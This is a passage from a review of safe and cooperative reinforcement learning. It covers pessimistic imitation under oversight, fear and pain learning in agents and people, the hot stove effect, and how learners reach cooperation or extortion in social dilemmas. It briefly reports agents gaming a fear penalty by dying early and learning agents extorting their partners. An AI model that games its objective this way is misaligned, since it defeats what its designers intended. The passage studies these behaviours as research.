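Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base with a pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The imitator then takes action A with probability 0.7, never takes action B, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

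If the true model of the demonstrators is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. It follows that

KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrators)

A limit on how far the agent's policy can move from the imitator then also limits how far it can move from the people being imitated, and actions those people would never take remain forbidden. An ordinary base policy does not give the overseer this bound.

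Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, so the proposal has no experimental support. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might work as one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to people may limit how far an agent can surpass them.

The agent would also need people available to answer its questions. The theory guarantees that the probability of asking falls towards zero, but it could fall almost as slowly as 1/∛t, where t is the number of steps so far. At that rate, after a million steps the agent would have asked about 15,000 questions and would still be asking at about 1% of steps.

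## Separate learning systems for fear and pain

Shields, mentors and trusted policies all supply caution from outside the learner. Animals often have to supply their own, which they do partly by learning about punishment separately from reward. This separate system can make an animal withdraw from something even when it expects a reward for continuing. Several research groups have built agents that learn this way. Tests on people and animals show how such a system can work and how caution can persist after it stops being useful.

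### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

The Pavlovian system learns what a cue predicts and triggers a built-in response, such as freezing or withdrawal, whether or not the response helps. The instrumental system learns which actions bring good or bad outcomes, as Q-learning does. If a tone comes before an electric shock, a rat soon freezes when it hears the tone. If pressing a lever would prevent the shock, the rat can learn to press it, but it first has to overcome the urge to freeze.

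In reinforcement learning terms, the Pavlovian system learns a value for each state, and the instrumental system learns a value for each action in each state. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the Pavlovian system has 100 values to learn and the instrumental system has 400, so the Pavlovian system needs less experience to become useful. But it can't distinguish a harmful action from a helpful one in the same state.

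People show the effects of both systems. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants had to learn whether to press a button or leave it alone to escape an unpleasant sound. They were better at learning to leave the button alone before the sound started, and better at learning to press it once the sound was playing. A purely instrumental learner should find the two equally easy, because the right choice had the same effect in both cases. The bias was stronger in people with anxiety disorders, especially when they were also under threat of a shock.

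Brain studies partly separate the systems for learning fear and learning to avoid pain. Yamamori and Robinson report that activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, tracks how fast people update their expectations as they learn to fear a cue. In animals, inactivating the amygdala disrupts this adjustment. When people learn which actions avoid pain, prediction errors appear in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the brainstem. But both kinds of learning produce prediction errors in the striatum, so the systems seem to partly overlap.

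### Mixing two values

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built an agent with one system of each kind. The instrumental system is an ordinary Q-learner, which learns from the feedback R, whether R is positive or negative. The Pavlovian fear system ignores rewards and learns only from pain, p:

p = −min(R, 0)

new V(s) = old V(s) + η(p + γV(s′) − V(s))

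V(s) is the future pain the agent expects from state s. The agent then scores each action before choosing by softmax:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV(s)

score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much fear counts. Suppose approaching an object has an instrumental value of 1, withdrawing has a value of 0, and the expected pain is 0.5. With a softmax temperature of 0.25, the agent behaves as follows:

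| Weight ω | Score for approaching | Score for withdrawing | Chance of approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 20% |

The two scores are equal at ω = ⅔. Above that, the agent usually withdraws, even though its instrumental system assigns a higher value to approaching after accounting for the pain.

A designer can fix ω or let it vary with recent surprise. In the flexible version, the agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its prediction errors. With the settings for the main simulation,

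new Ω = 0.94 × old Ω + 0.06 × |δ|

ω = min(6.5 × Ω, 1)

If Ω is 0.05 and the agent makes an error of 0.5, Ω rises to 0.077 and ω rises from about 0.33 to 0.50. As the agent's predictions improve, Ω falls and the instrumental system takes over. Something similar may happen in people. Mahajan and colleagues cite a study in which weak electrical stimulation over part of the prefrontal cortex changed the strength of the Pavlovian bias, which suggests this region helps balance the two systems.

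Oddly, a pleasant surprise also makes the agent more fearful, because the average ignores the sign of an error. The agent also takes its first steps without fear, since Ω and V both start at zero. It still needs prior knowledge, and the simulated agent gets its withdrawal actions from earlier training in the same environment, with punishments only. Mahajan and colleagues treat this training as a stand-in for evolution. A robot would have to acquire this knowledge too, and one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that such training would expose it to a vast amount of danger.

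### Safety against speed

In the main simulation, the agent crossed a grid to a goal worth +1, and some cells on the way caused pain of 0.1. The agent slipped sideways on one move in ten. Mahajan and colleagues measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 episodes and efficiency by the total number of steps.

The agent accumulated less pain than a plain Q-learner when ω was fixed at 0.1 or 0.5, and it was safer but slower at 0.5 than at 0.1. At 0.9, it did badly on both safety and speed because its strong pain avoidance interfered with reaching the goal. The agent with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

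This comparison somewhat favours the flexible agent, because Mahajan and colleagues tuned its two settings separately for each environment and compared it with only three fixed weights. They claim only that some setting eases the conflict between safety and efficiency, and further simulations gave similar results with other settings and grids. They also acknowledge that average surprise can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. The flexible weight stopped falling at 0.42 because the sideways slips kept causing errors that learning could not remove. In a noisy environment, such an agent would stay fearful of familiar places.

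Fear can also keep an agent from learning about a better reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but even the safest path to the right brought at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better. An agent without fear went to both arms about equally often. As Mahajan and colleagues raised the fixed weight, the agent went right less often, so the value of the larger reward spread back through fewer of the states leading to it. The agent therefore avoided the right arm partly because it had never properly learned what was there.

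Past a certain point, more fear doesn't make the agent safer. In a third environment, where three routes to the goal caused different amounts of pain, raising the fixed weight on fear reduced total pain up to a weight of about 0.7. Above that, both pain and the number of steps could rise, because the agent wandered around the painless cells looking for the reward and kept slipping into painful ones.

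### Stung by a jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues then tested whether people adjust their fear in this way. In a virtual-reality game, 28 healthy volunteers met a jellyfish in each of 240 trials and had to either touch it or pull their hand back. A wrong choice usually led to a real electric shock, at 80% of the strongest level the participant was willing to tolerate for the whole session.

The jellyfish came in four colours. Touching the first colour avoided a shock 80% of the time, as did withdrawing from the second. The other two gave a shock half the time whatever the participant did, so participants could not control the outcome. Halfway through, without warning, these two began to behave like the first two. If people's fear increases with uncertainty, their bias towards withdrawing should have been stronger in the first half.

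Participants received 89 shocks on average. They would have received about 120 by choosing at random and about 66 if they had known all the rules from the start, so they learned a fair amount.

Direct comparisons of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect. Mahajan and colleagues explain that these comparisons can't distinguish fearful withdrawals from random exploratory ones, so they fitted four models to the data. The simplest learned only from shocks. The second added a constant preference for touching or withdrawing, the third added a fixed fear bias, and the fourth let the fear bias vary with surprise. The fourth fitted best, both for choices alone and for choices together with reaction times. But adding the constant preference, which for most people favoured touching the jellyfish, improved the fit more than any other single change.

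This is fairly weak evidence for flexible fear. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so a bias that simply faded with time, for example because people got used to the shocks, would have produced much the same results. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stringent test would also need cues that become less certain halfway through. Brain and skin-conductance recordings might have helped, but movement made them too noisy to use.

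### Whether one system would do

A reviewer of the paper raised the more basic objection that a single Q-learner with larger punishments might behave just as safely, and the simulations never tested one. Mahajan and colleagues accepted this and say they don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary, but suggest it may be how the brain becomes more sensitive to punishment. The fear system's location in the brain is well established, whereas brain-imaging studies haven't reliably found a place where the brain scales punishments up.

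They also argue that larger rewards can't erase a separate memory of punishment. This is true only in a limited sense, because a large reward can still outweigh the memory. If a reward raises the instrumental value of approaching from 1 to 10, an agent with ω = 0.9 scores approaching at 1.0 and withdrawing at 0.45, so it approaches. The same reviewer noted that for a large enough reward the agent would walk to its death. A larger reward can't override a cost budget in this way. The fear system also learns from the overall feedback at each step, so a pain of 1 that arrives together with a reward of 3 isn't recorded.

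Animals can also become less cautious. Mahajan and Seymour describe work by Goldstein and colleagues in which hunger or thirst suppressed lasting pain from an injury. This makes sense for an animal that would otherwise starve, but an overseer would probably not want a robot's safety limits to loosen whenever its battery ran low.

For an overseer, the best argument for separate systems may be that raising ω changes the agent's choices at the next step, while doubling the punishments in a single system changes behaviour only after more learning. The overseer can also inspect the expected pain on its own, without working out how much of a single value comes from pain and how much from reward. Lowering ω again works less well, because the agent can't choose a route it never learned about while ω was high.

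### Agents with a pain signal

MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour introduced in 2017, gives an agent separate action values for reward and punishment. Mahajan and Seymour report that Wang and colleagues later extended it to neural networks and tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that navigated mazes using a laser scanner and camera images. Learning early to avoid pain helped the robot reach its goals later. But fear made this harder in a T-shaped maze, where the painful cells lay on the only path to the larger reward.

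*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agents that searched a walled area for a radio beacon. A Pavlovian module learned to favour gateways and avoid areas without satellite positioning. Some agents still entered those areas in the first episode, but by episode 1,200 the group finished in 31 steps. The paper reports faster learning and safer navigation than with standard methods. But the designers set the Pavlovian rewards by hand, at +8 for a gateway and −8 for an area without positioning, so some of the benefit may come from their prior knowledge.

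Fear can also be added to an agent's reward as a penalty. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a simulated pavement beside a road. Stepping into the road ends the episode but carries no penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no signal that this is a mistake. They first gave the agent 38 short examples of someone approaching the danger and 38 of someone moving safely. A neural network then compared the agent's last three views with these examples and penalised the agent when the similarity to the dangerous ones exceeded a threshold.

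An episode could last at most 150 steps. Agents without fear lasted 115 steps on average, those with a low threshold 129, those with a medium threshold 135, and those with a high threshold, which penalised only close matches, 108. But an agent that never moved would have lasted all 150. The average task reward was 0.001 or less at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for agents that had a good policy to draw on. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the poor task results partly to their learning algorithm, which explores little.

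An earlier version of the method, which compared single images, gave some fear penalty at every step but none for dying, so the agents learned to reduce their total penalty by dying early. They lasted only 61 steps and collected an average penalty of 29.6, or about 0.5 per step. At that rate, surviving to the end would have brought the total to about 73.

### Remembering what hurt

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, asks how useful a pain signal is to an agent that has only one body. (Nociception is the sensing of damage to the body.) Such an agent faces a version of the two-doors problem, because it can't find out how fast its body wears without wearing it out.

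The agent in this study has a fixed policy. It chooses the best-paid mix of activities whose remembered pain stays below a ceiling, and it assumes that activities it doesn't remember are painless. Suppose the ceiling is 0.38 and the agent can do one of three jobs at a time. Heavy work pays 10 and has a pain level of 0.6, medium work pays 8 with a pain level of 0.5, and light work pays 6 with a pain level of 0.2. The agent tries heavy work first, then medium work, which it wrongly assumes is painless, and then settles on light work. An agent that remembers only its latest job returns to heavy work after trying medium work, and alternates between the two for as long as its body lasts.

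Maass simulated the knees of 2,000 floor layers, using published rates of cartilage loss. Kneeling work pays best but wears down the knee, and a worker's career ends when they can no longer produce enough.

| What the worker does | Average age when work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain, remembers only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
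| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Memory therefore accounts for most of the gain. Without it, a worker returned to heavy work 6.6 times in an average career. Compared with working at full effort, feeling and remembering pain lengthened 69% of careers and shortened none, though 23% of workers produced less. Sparing the knee from the start gave the longest careers, but only a worker who already knows which work is gentle can do that.

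When Maass trained agents over many simulated bodies, the pain signal and its memory added only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output. The agents had already learned a gentler schedule during training, so they had less to learn from pain. Similarly, a simulated rover got most of its extra service life from caution alone, because its wear was predictable.

Memory can be a disadvantage. A simulated care robot that lifts patients lasted about 52 months without the pain signal and 323 with it, but adding memory shortened that by 34 months because the robot could already directly read how much harm each activity did. In a simulated fleet of machines with hidden defects, however, agents lost 15% of machines with both the signal and memory, and more than half if either was missing. Maass concludes that pain is useful when a threat is unpredictable for the individual, easy to avoid and very harmful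 if ignored. The fleet result supports this, since he predicted it before building that simulation. But all four cases are simulations, and limiting how much of the day the floor layers spent kneeling reversed the result in their case.

### Fear of new things

Animals have some fear before anything has hurt them. Mahajan and Seymour describe neophobia, the fear of novel things, as a pessimistic starting value, and link it to dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum. Such a starting value would fix a weakness of the avoidance agent, which starts without any fear.

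But a fixed starting value can't be the whole explanation. If an animal values an unfamiliar object at −1 and staying away at 0, it should never approach the object and so never learn that it is harmless. Real animals approach, retreat and approach again. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that animals keep several values with different starting points, and that a changing belief about the threat determines how much each value counts.

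Individual animals also differ in how cautiously they explore. Shen and Dayan modelled mice exploring an unfamiliar and possibly dangerous object, and reproduced the whole range from brave to timid by varying how much weight a mouse gave to the worst outcomes, as measured by CVaR, and how dangerous it expected the object to be. Changing the behaviour of two equally timid agents may therefore require different treatments. Evidence that the object is safe should change an agent's expectation but wouldn't change how much it cares about rare disasters.

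### Anxiety as misplaced pessimism

Mahajan and Seymour describe a model of anxiety by Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw that relaxes Q-learning's assumption that the agent will act optimally from the next step on. The model's agent values its next state as a weighted average of the values of the best and worst actions there, with weight β on the worst.

Suppose an agent at a cliff edge can step back, for a reward of 0, or fall, for a reward of −100. Q-learning values the edge at 0 because it assumes the agent will step back. With β = 0.5, the edge is worth −50. One step from the edge, the agent can turn back or go on to the edge, so that position is worth −25. The position two steps away is worth −12.5, and the one five steps away is still worth about −1.6, even though an agent there is in no danger.

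Fear therefore spreads to places far from the threat, and the agent avoids them all. This happens because the agent believes it has little control over outcomes, so it expects to fail to avoid the cliff even though it knows how dangerous the cliff is. This explanation fits some features of anxiety well, such as fear that spreads from one situation to similar ones, though Yamamori and Robinson say its support comes from simulations.

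There is better evidence that anxious people learn from reward and punishment differently than other people do. Yamamori and Robinson report an analysis of 27 studies, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people with anxiety or depression learned faster from punishments and more slowly from rewards than others did. The analysis pooled the two conditions, so it doesn't show whether the difference is associated with anxiety, depression or both.

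Mahajan and colleagues propose that anxiety and chronic pain may involve a failure to reduce fear once the world has become predictable. For example, someone who avoids moving after an injury never discovers that moving has stopped hurting. This suggests that treatment should help patients tell which outcomes they can control, rather than try to reduce their fear in every situation. Nobody has yet tested this in patients.

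### The hot stove effect

Even a learner with no fear and no bias can learn to avoid harmless options. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays +3 or −2 equally often, which is +0.5 on average. A learner tries the risky option and keeps choosing it until its average payoff falls below 0, then switches permanently to the safe option. Half of all learners lose on the first try and give up the better option immediately. Others give it up later, for example after a win and two losses, when their average is −⅓. About 75% eventually give it up.

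Learners underrate the risky option more often than they overrate it because their own choices determine what evidence they get. A learner that overrates the option keeps trying it and corrects its estimate, but one that underrates it stops trying it and never learns of the mistake. If every learner had to try the option ten times before deciding, only about 17% would give it up.

Identical agents can therefore behave quite differently because of luck on their first few tries. An overseer who has seen an agent's payoffs can predict perfectly whether it will avoid the option, but can't conclude from the avoidance that the option is dangerous. Watching for longer won't help, because an agent that avoids the option produces no new evidence about it.

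More tries cure the problem only if the learner weighs wins and losses equally. Suppose it corrects its estimate by 30% of the error after a bad surprise, but by only 10% after a good one. Its estimate of the risky option then settles around −0.75, where the two corrections balance:

0.1 × (3 − V) = 0.3 × (V + 2)

This learner would reject the better option no matter how much experience it had. Something similar seems to happen in people. Mahajan and Seymour describe an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which people who learned more from negative prediction errors were also more averse to risk.

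Exposure therapy resembles the ten compulsory tries in that the patient repeatedly meets the feared thing and nothing bad happens. Yamamori and Robinson note that the fear sometimes returns, possibly because the patient has formed a new memory of safety that competes with the old memory but leaves it intact. In rodents, removing the danger gradually instead of all at once seems to alter the original memory more, and it makes the fear less likely to return. If an agent stored punishments in a separate memory that rewards couldn't overwrite, its caution might be similarly hard to remove.

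### How people seek information

A learner can avoid the hot stove effect by counting what it would gain from knowing more. Suppose it knows that a risky option gives a reward of +3 or −2, but not how often, and it starts by treating every chance of winning as equally likely. After one loss, it should estimate the chance of winning at ⅓, so trying the option again would give −⅓ on average. With one or two choices left, it should stop trying the option. With three left, it would break even by trying again, and with four it would gain 0.2 on average, because after a win the option would be worth using for the remaining choices.

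People do something similar. In a 2014 experiment, Robert Wilson and colleagues had participants choose between two slot machines, with either one choice left or six. With six left, participants more often picked the machine they knew less about and also chose more randomly. People seem to explore partly to gain information and partly by chance, and to do more of both when they have time to use what they learn. This should protect them from some of the hot stove effect, at least when they know they will face the same choice again.

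Mahajan and Seymour describe a model in which an injured animal accepts some pain for information because it can't observe the state of its own body directly. Prodding the injury hurts, but it may prevent a larger loss later by showing whether the injury has healed.

However, threat makes people more hesitant. Yamamori and Robinson describe games in which people collect rewards while a predator may catch them. Players avoid more as the threat grows, and they are slower to move even when they do go for the reward. Some of this caution is reasonable. Ten tries of the risky option can lose at most 20 and earn 5 on average, so a learner that can bear the loss should make them. But if the bad outcome were death instead of a loss of 2, the learner would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving all ten tries.

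## What cooperation is and when self-interested learners reach it

Fear and caution govern how an agent deals with danger to itself. When several agents learn side by side, each one's actions affect the others' rewards, and designers usually want them to cooperate. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperation as a group's ability to pursue a common interest successfully and by choice, even when each member is tempted to act selfishly.

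A cooperator gives something up but ends up better off than if everyone had acted selfishly. Agents with no temptation to act selfishly only have to coordinate. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor, for example, must settle who passes on which side, but neither gains by breaking the arrangement. An obedient agent doesn't choose to share. If a robot shares a charging station because its operator ordered it to, it will stop when the order changes, whatever the other robot does. An altruistic robot might give some of its own charge to a stranded robot it will never meet again, and get nothing in return.

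The definition covers only the interests of the group. Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating, at their customers' expense.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

An independent learner treats the other agent as part of its environment. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose B cooperates with probability p. A's average payoffs are then

cooperating: 3p

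defecting: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting earns A 1 + p more on average than cooperating, where p is the probability that B cooperates, so A gains most from defecting when B is most cooperative. At p = 0.9, A gets an average of 2.7 by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting. As A's estimates approach these values, A defects more often, and B learns to do the same. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1, which confirms its estimate that defecting is better.

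Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b, with b larger than c. If agents play each round on its own, with no memory of earlier rounds, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent's preferred action is also its best one, whatever the exploration rate.

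They also found that two Q-learners with identical, optimistic starting estimates can spend most of their time cooperating by mistake if their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 29% for b = 2 and c = 1. While both prefer cooperation, they rarely try defection, so their estimate of it rises slowly. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperation, both start defecting, get almost nothing, and quickly lower their estimate of defection again. This cooperation disappears if the agents explore more, so an overseer who saw it only at a low exploration rate could easily mistake it for lasting cooperation.

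Larger populations also drift toward defection. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) simulated 32 deep Q-learners that played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network and saw only each opponent's last move. In random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks had less mutual defection. In one type of network, it never exceeded 60% of interactions when the average path between two agents was longer than three links.

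### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is a single move. Outside such games, an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, brought this problem to deep reinforcement learning. They train some policies that behave cooperatively and others that behave selfishly, match them against each other, and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. The environment is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies

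R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

R is the return from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator and S from cooperating with a defector. The last condition requires a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear of being exploited (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while after two hits. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents had become highly aggressive where apples were scarce or agents were removed for a long time. Where apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone.

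In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both receive a larger reward if they are close together when they catch it. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Giving the agents larger neural networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A more capable learner therefore gets better at whichever behaviour was previously too difficult, whether cooperative or aggressive, and the payoff table doesn't show which behaviour is harder to learn.

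A later test suite, Melting Pot, pairs agents with new partners, because agents that cooperate with their training partners may fail to do so with strangers. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides faster environments and uses Schelling diagrams to check that each one is a dilemma. These diagrams compare the payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of other cooperators changes. Other researchers changed the agents, either by altering their learning rules or by rewarding fairness.

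### When the future outweighs the temptation

Repeated play gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate, because the other agent can respond. Suppose both agents follow a rule called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. An agent that always cooperates gets 3 per round. One that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

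3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting 5.4. If γ is the chance that there will be another round, the agents need at least an even chance of meeting again.

The number of rounds must also be uncertain or unlimited. If both agents know which round is the last, nothing can deter defection in that round. The agents then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

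Patience favours cooperation here because the punishment for defecting comes later. In Gathering, however, a defector must spend time aiming and shooting before it can collect the extra apples, so patience favours defection. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor (γ) were more aggressive in this game. An overseer who raised γ to encourage cooperation could therefore reduce it.

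Even when γ is high enough, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If both agents always defect, an agent that switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1, and the other keeps defecting. Always defecting is therefore a best reply to itself at every γ.

### When learning reaches cooperation

Much of the older theory concerns populations in which successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. Geng and colleagues ask instead which strategies are stable for two agents that learn from their own rewards and remember only the last round. A strategy is stable if the learners return to it after a small disturbance to their value estimates. Their formulas give the following results for b = 5 and c = 1:

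| Strategy of both agents | Almost no exploration | 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Stable at any γ | Stable at any γ |
| Grim trigger (cooperate only if both just cooperated) | γ > 0.20 | 0.23 < γ < 0.89 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate if both just made the same move) | γ > 0.25 | γ > 0.32 |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the other's last move) | Never stable | Never stable |
| Always cooperate | Never stable | Never stable |

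Grim trigger has an upper limit on patience because the agents sometimes move at random. One accidental defection leaves them stuck in mutual defection until both cooperate in the same round. A very patient agent would rather keep cooperating until the other does so by chance, so it abandons the punishment. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the agents recover from an accidental defection in two rounds. Both defect once, and because they have now made the same move, both cooperate again.

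This quick recovery can make defection profitable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in the next, when both defect. Any discounting of future rewards then favors defection, so the strategy is never stable in that game. Whether a forgiving rule is stable depends on the payoffs as well as on how patient the agents are.

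Tit-for-tat is unstable for a different reason. A patient agent facing it does better by always cooperating, since that ends any cycle of retaliation that a random move starts. But two agents that have stopped retaliating are easy to exploit.

In Geng and colleagues' simulations, pairs of agents that initially preferred defection did learn win-stay, lose-shift. The agents were very patient, with γ = 0.999, and their exploration rate fell from 100% to 1%. Defection is also stable, but the agents escaped it because each update used a small batch of experiences, which made the updates noisy. In a simpler game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, agents escaped defection faster with smaller batches and stayed stuck in it with larger ones.

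This is good evidence that self-interested learners can reach cooperation unaided, at least in small games. But it also shows that an overseer can't predict the outcome from the rewards alone, because here batch size, which engineers often choose for speed, could determine whether two agents cooperated.

### One slip between two retaliators

Random moves also disrupt cooperation between agents that already cooperate. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move 1% of the time. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another error either restores mutual cooperation or leaves both defecting. Mutual defection also lasts until another error.

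In the long run, each of the four combinations of moves is equally common. The players cooperate half the time and average

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

instead of 3. An overseer who has seen the last round can predict each player's next move with 99% accuracy, but a forecast for a distant round is no better than a coin toss. Each player follows a perfectly regular rule, and the regularity doesn't carry over to the pair.

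Making fewer errors only delays the decline in cooperation. By the hundredth round, each player cooperates about 57% of the time if the error rate is 1%, and about 91% if it is 0.1%. Both figures eventually fall to 50% because errors start and end feuds at the same rate.

A forgiving rule breaks this symmetry. Suppose each player intends to cooperate after a cooperative move, and also after 30% of defections. With errors of 1%, the chance of cooperating is 0.99 after cooperation and 0.304 after defection, so the long-run rate x satisfies

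x = 0.99x + 0.304(1 − x)

This gives x ≈ 0.97 and an average payoff of about 2.97. The players can't forgive much more often than this. A player who deliberately defects gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates. When the partner retaliates 70% of the time, the expected loss is 2.1, just enough to deter a very patient player. If the partner forgave half of all defections, the expected loss would be only 1.5, less than the gain.

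Limits on exploration become much more useful once players are forgiving. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% reduces defections from about 3.2% of moves to 0.3%, and the improvement lasts. But learners that start in mutual defection need some random variation to discover anything better. A designer could let agents explore freely in a practice game where defection does no harm, then restrict random moves when they start real work.

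Agents can also learn to forgive. When Geng and colleagues let a population choose among 100 strategies that respond to the other player's last move, the population went from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a strategy that forgave about a quarter of defections. After that, the most common strategy kept cycling while cooperation stayed close to 100%. At that stage, an overseer could have predicted how much the agents would cooperate, but not which strategy they would be using to maintain cooperation.

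### Taking account of the other's learning

The agents described so far respond to each other's moves. An agent can also account for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced such a learner, called LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to increase its return against the other agent's current policy, whereas LOLA adjusts its policy to increase its expected return after the other agent's next update.

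Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy settings, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and η the other agent's learning rate. With one setting each, LOLA assumes that the other agent will take the step

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

and changes its own setting in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁)

The first term is the ordinary one. The extra term multiplies how much the LOLA agent gains from a change in the other agent by how much the LOLA agent can influence that change.

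Suppose θ₁ is how strongly A reciprocates and θ₂ is how often B cooperates. Each unit increase in θ₁ currently lowers A's payoff by 0.5, so an ordinary learner would reciprocate less. But it also increases B's next step towards cooperation by 0.4, and each unit of θ₂ adds 3 to A's payoff. LOLA's extra term is therefore 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which makes the total −0.5 + 1.2 = +0.7, so LOLA reciprocates more.

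*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents with table-based policies learn a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Self-interested agents can therefore learn to cooperate without changes to their rewards.

LOLA's main weakness is that it assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner that will adapt to it. When both agents use LOLA, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA's extra term may also push agents away from a stable outcome where ordinary learners would stay.

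*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the failure to agents that press ahead because they expect the other to give way. Its remedy includes restoring a gradient term that the original method dropped, which accounts for how A's own setting changes the value of B's step.

### Agents that infer whom they are playing

In a second family of methods, one agent learns from experience how to influence another, instead of calculating the other agent's update. The first agent learns slowly, over many updates by the second, which is a faster and more naive learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents don't need these separate roles.

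The agents use sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, and play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent with randomly chosen fixed responses. Nobody tells the agent which it is facing, so it has to work this out from the moves. Two training algorithms each led to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

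1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one and switch to the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, which means taking an unfair share while still making cooperation the other's best reply.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then through training.

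In a simple case of extortion, the extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent that always cooperates averages 1.8. It would average 1.7 by alternating and 1 by always defecting, so a patient opponent cooperates. The extorter then averages 3.8, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. But two such extorters soon defect against each other forever, which gives both a reason to cooperate more often.

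Cooperation depended on the mixture of opponents. Agents that trained only with other learners ended in mutual defection. Agents that were told whom they were facing also ended in mutual defection, because they no longer needed to adapt during the game, so the other agent could not shape their behavior.

Son and colleagues also found that identifying opponents can harm cooperation, but for a different reason. In their experiments, agents chose their partners. When agents had a record of only each opponent's last move, also showing them the opponent's identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions, because defectors could pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When the record covered five or ten moves, cooperation with identities was above 50% and not clearly different from the level without them.

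These results suggest that a change as small as adding labels, which a designer might well expect to help agents cooperate, can reverse the outcome. However, both studies used simple games, and Weis and colleagues tested only pairs.

### Learning when to cooperate and when to punish

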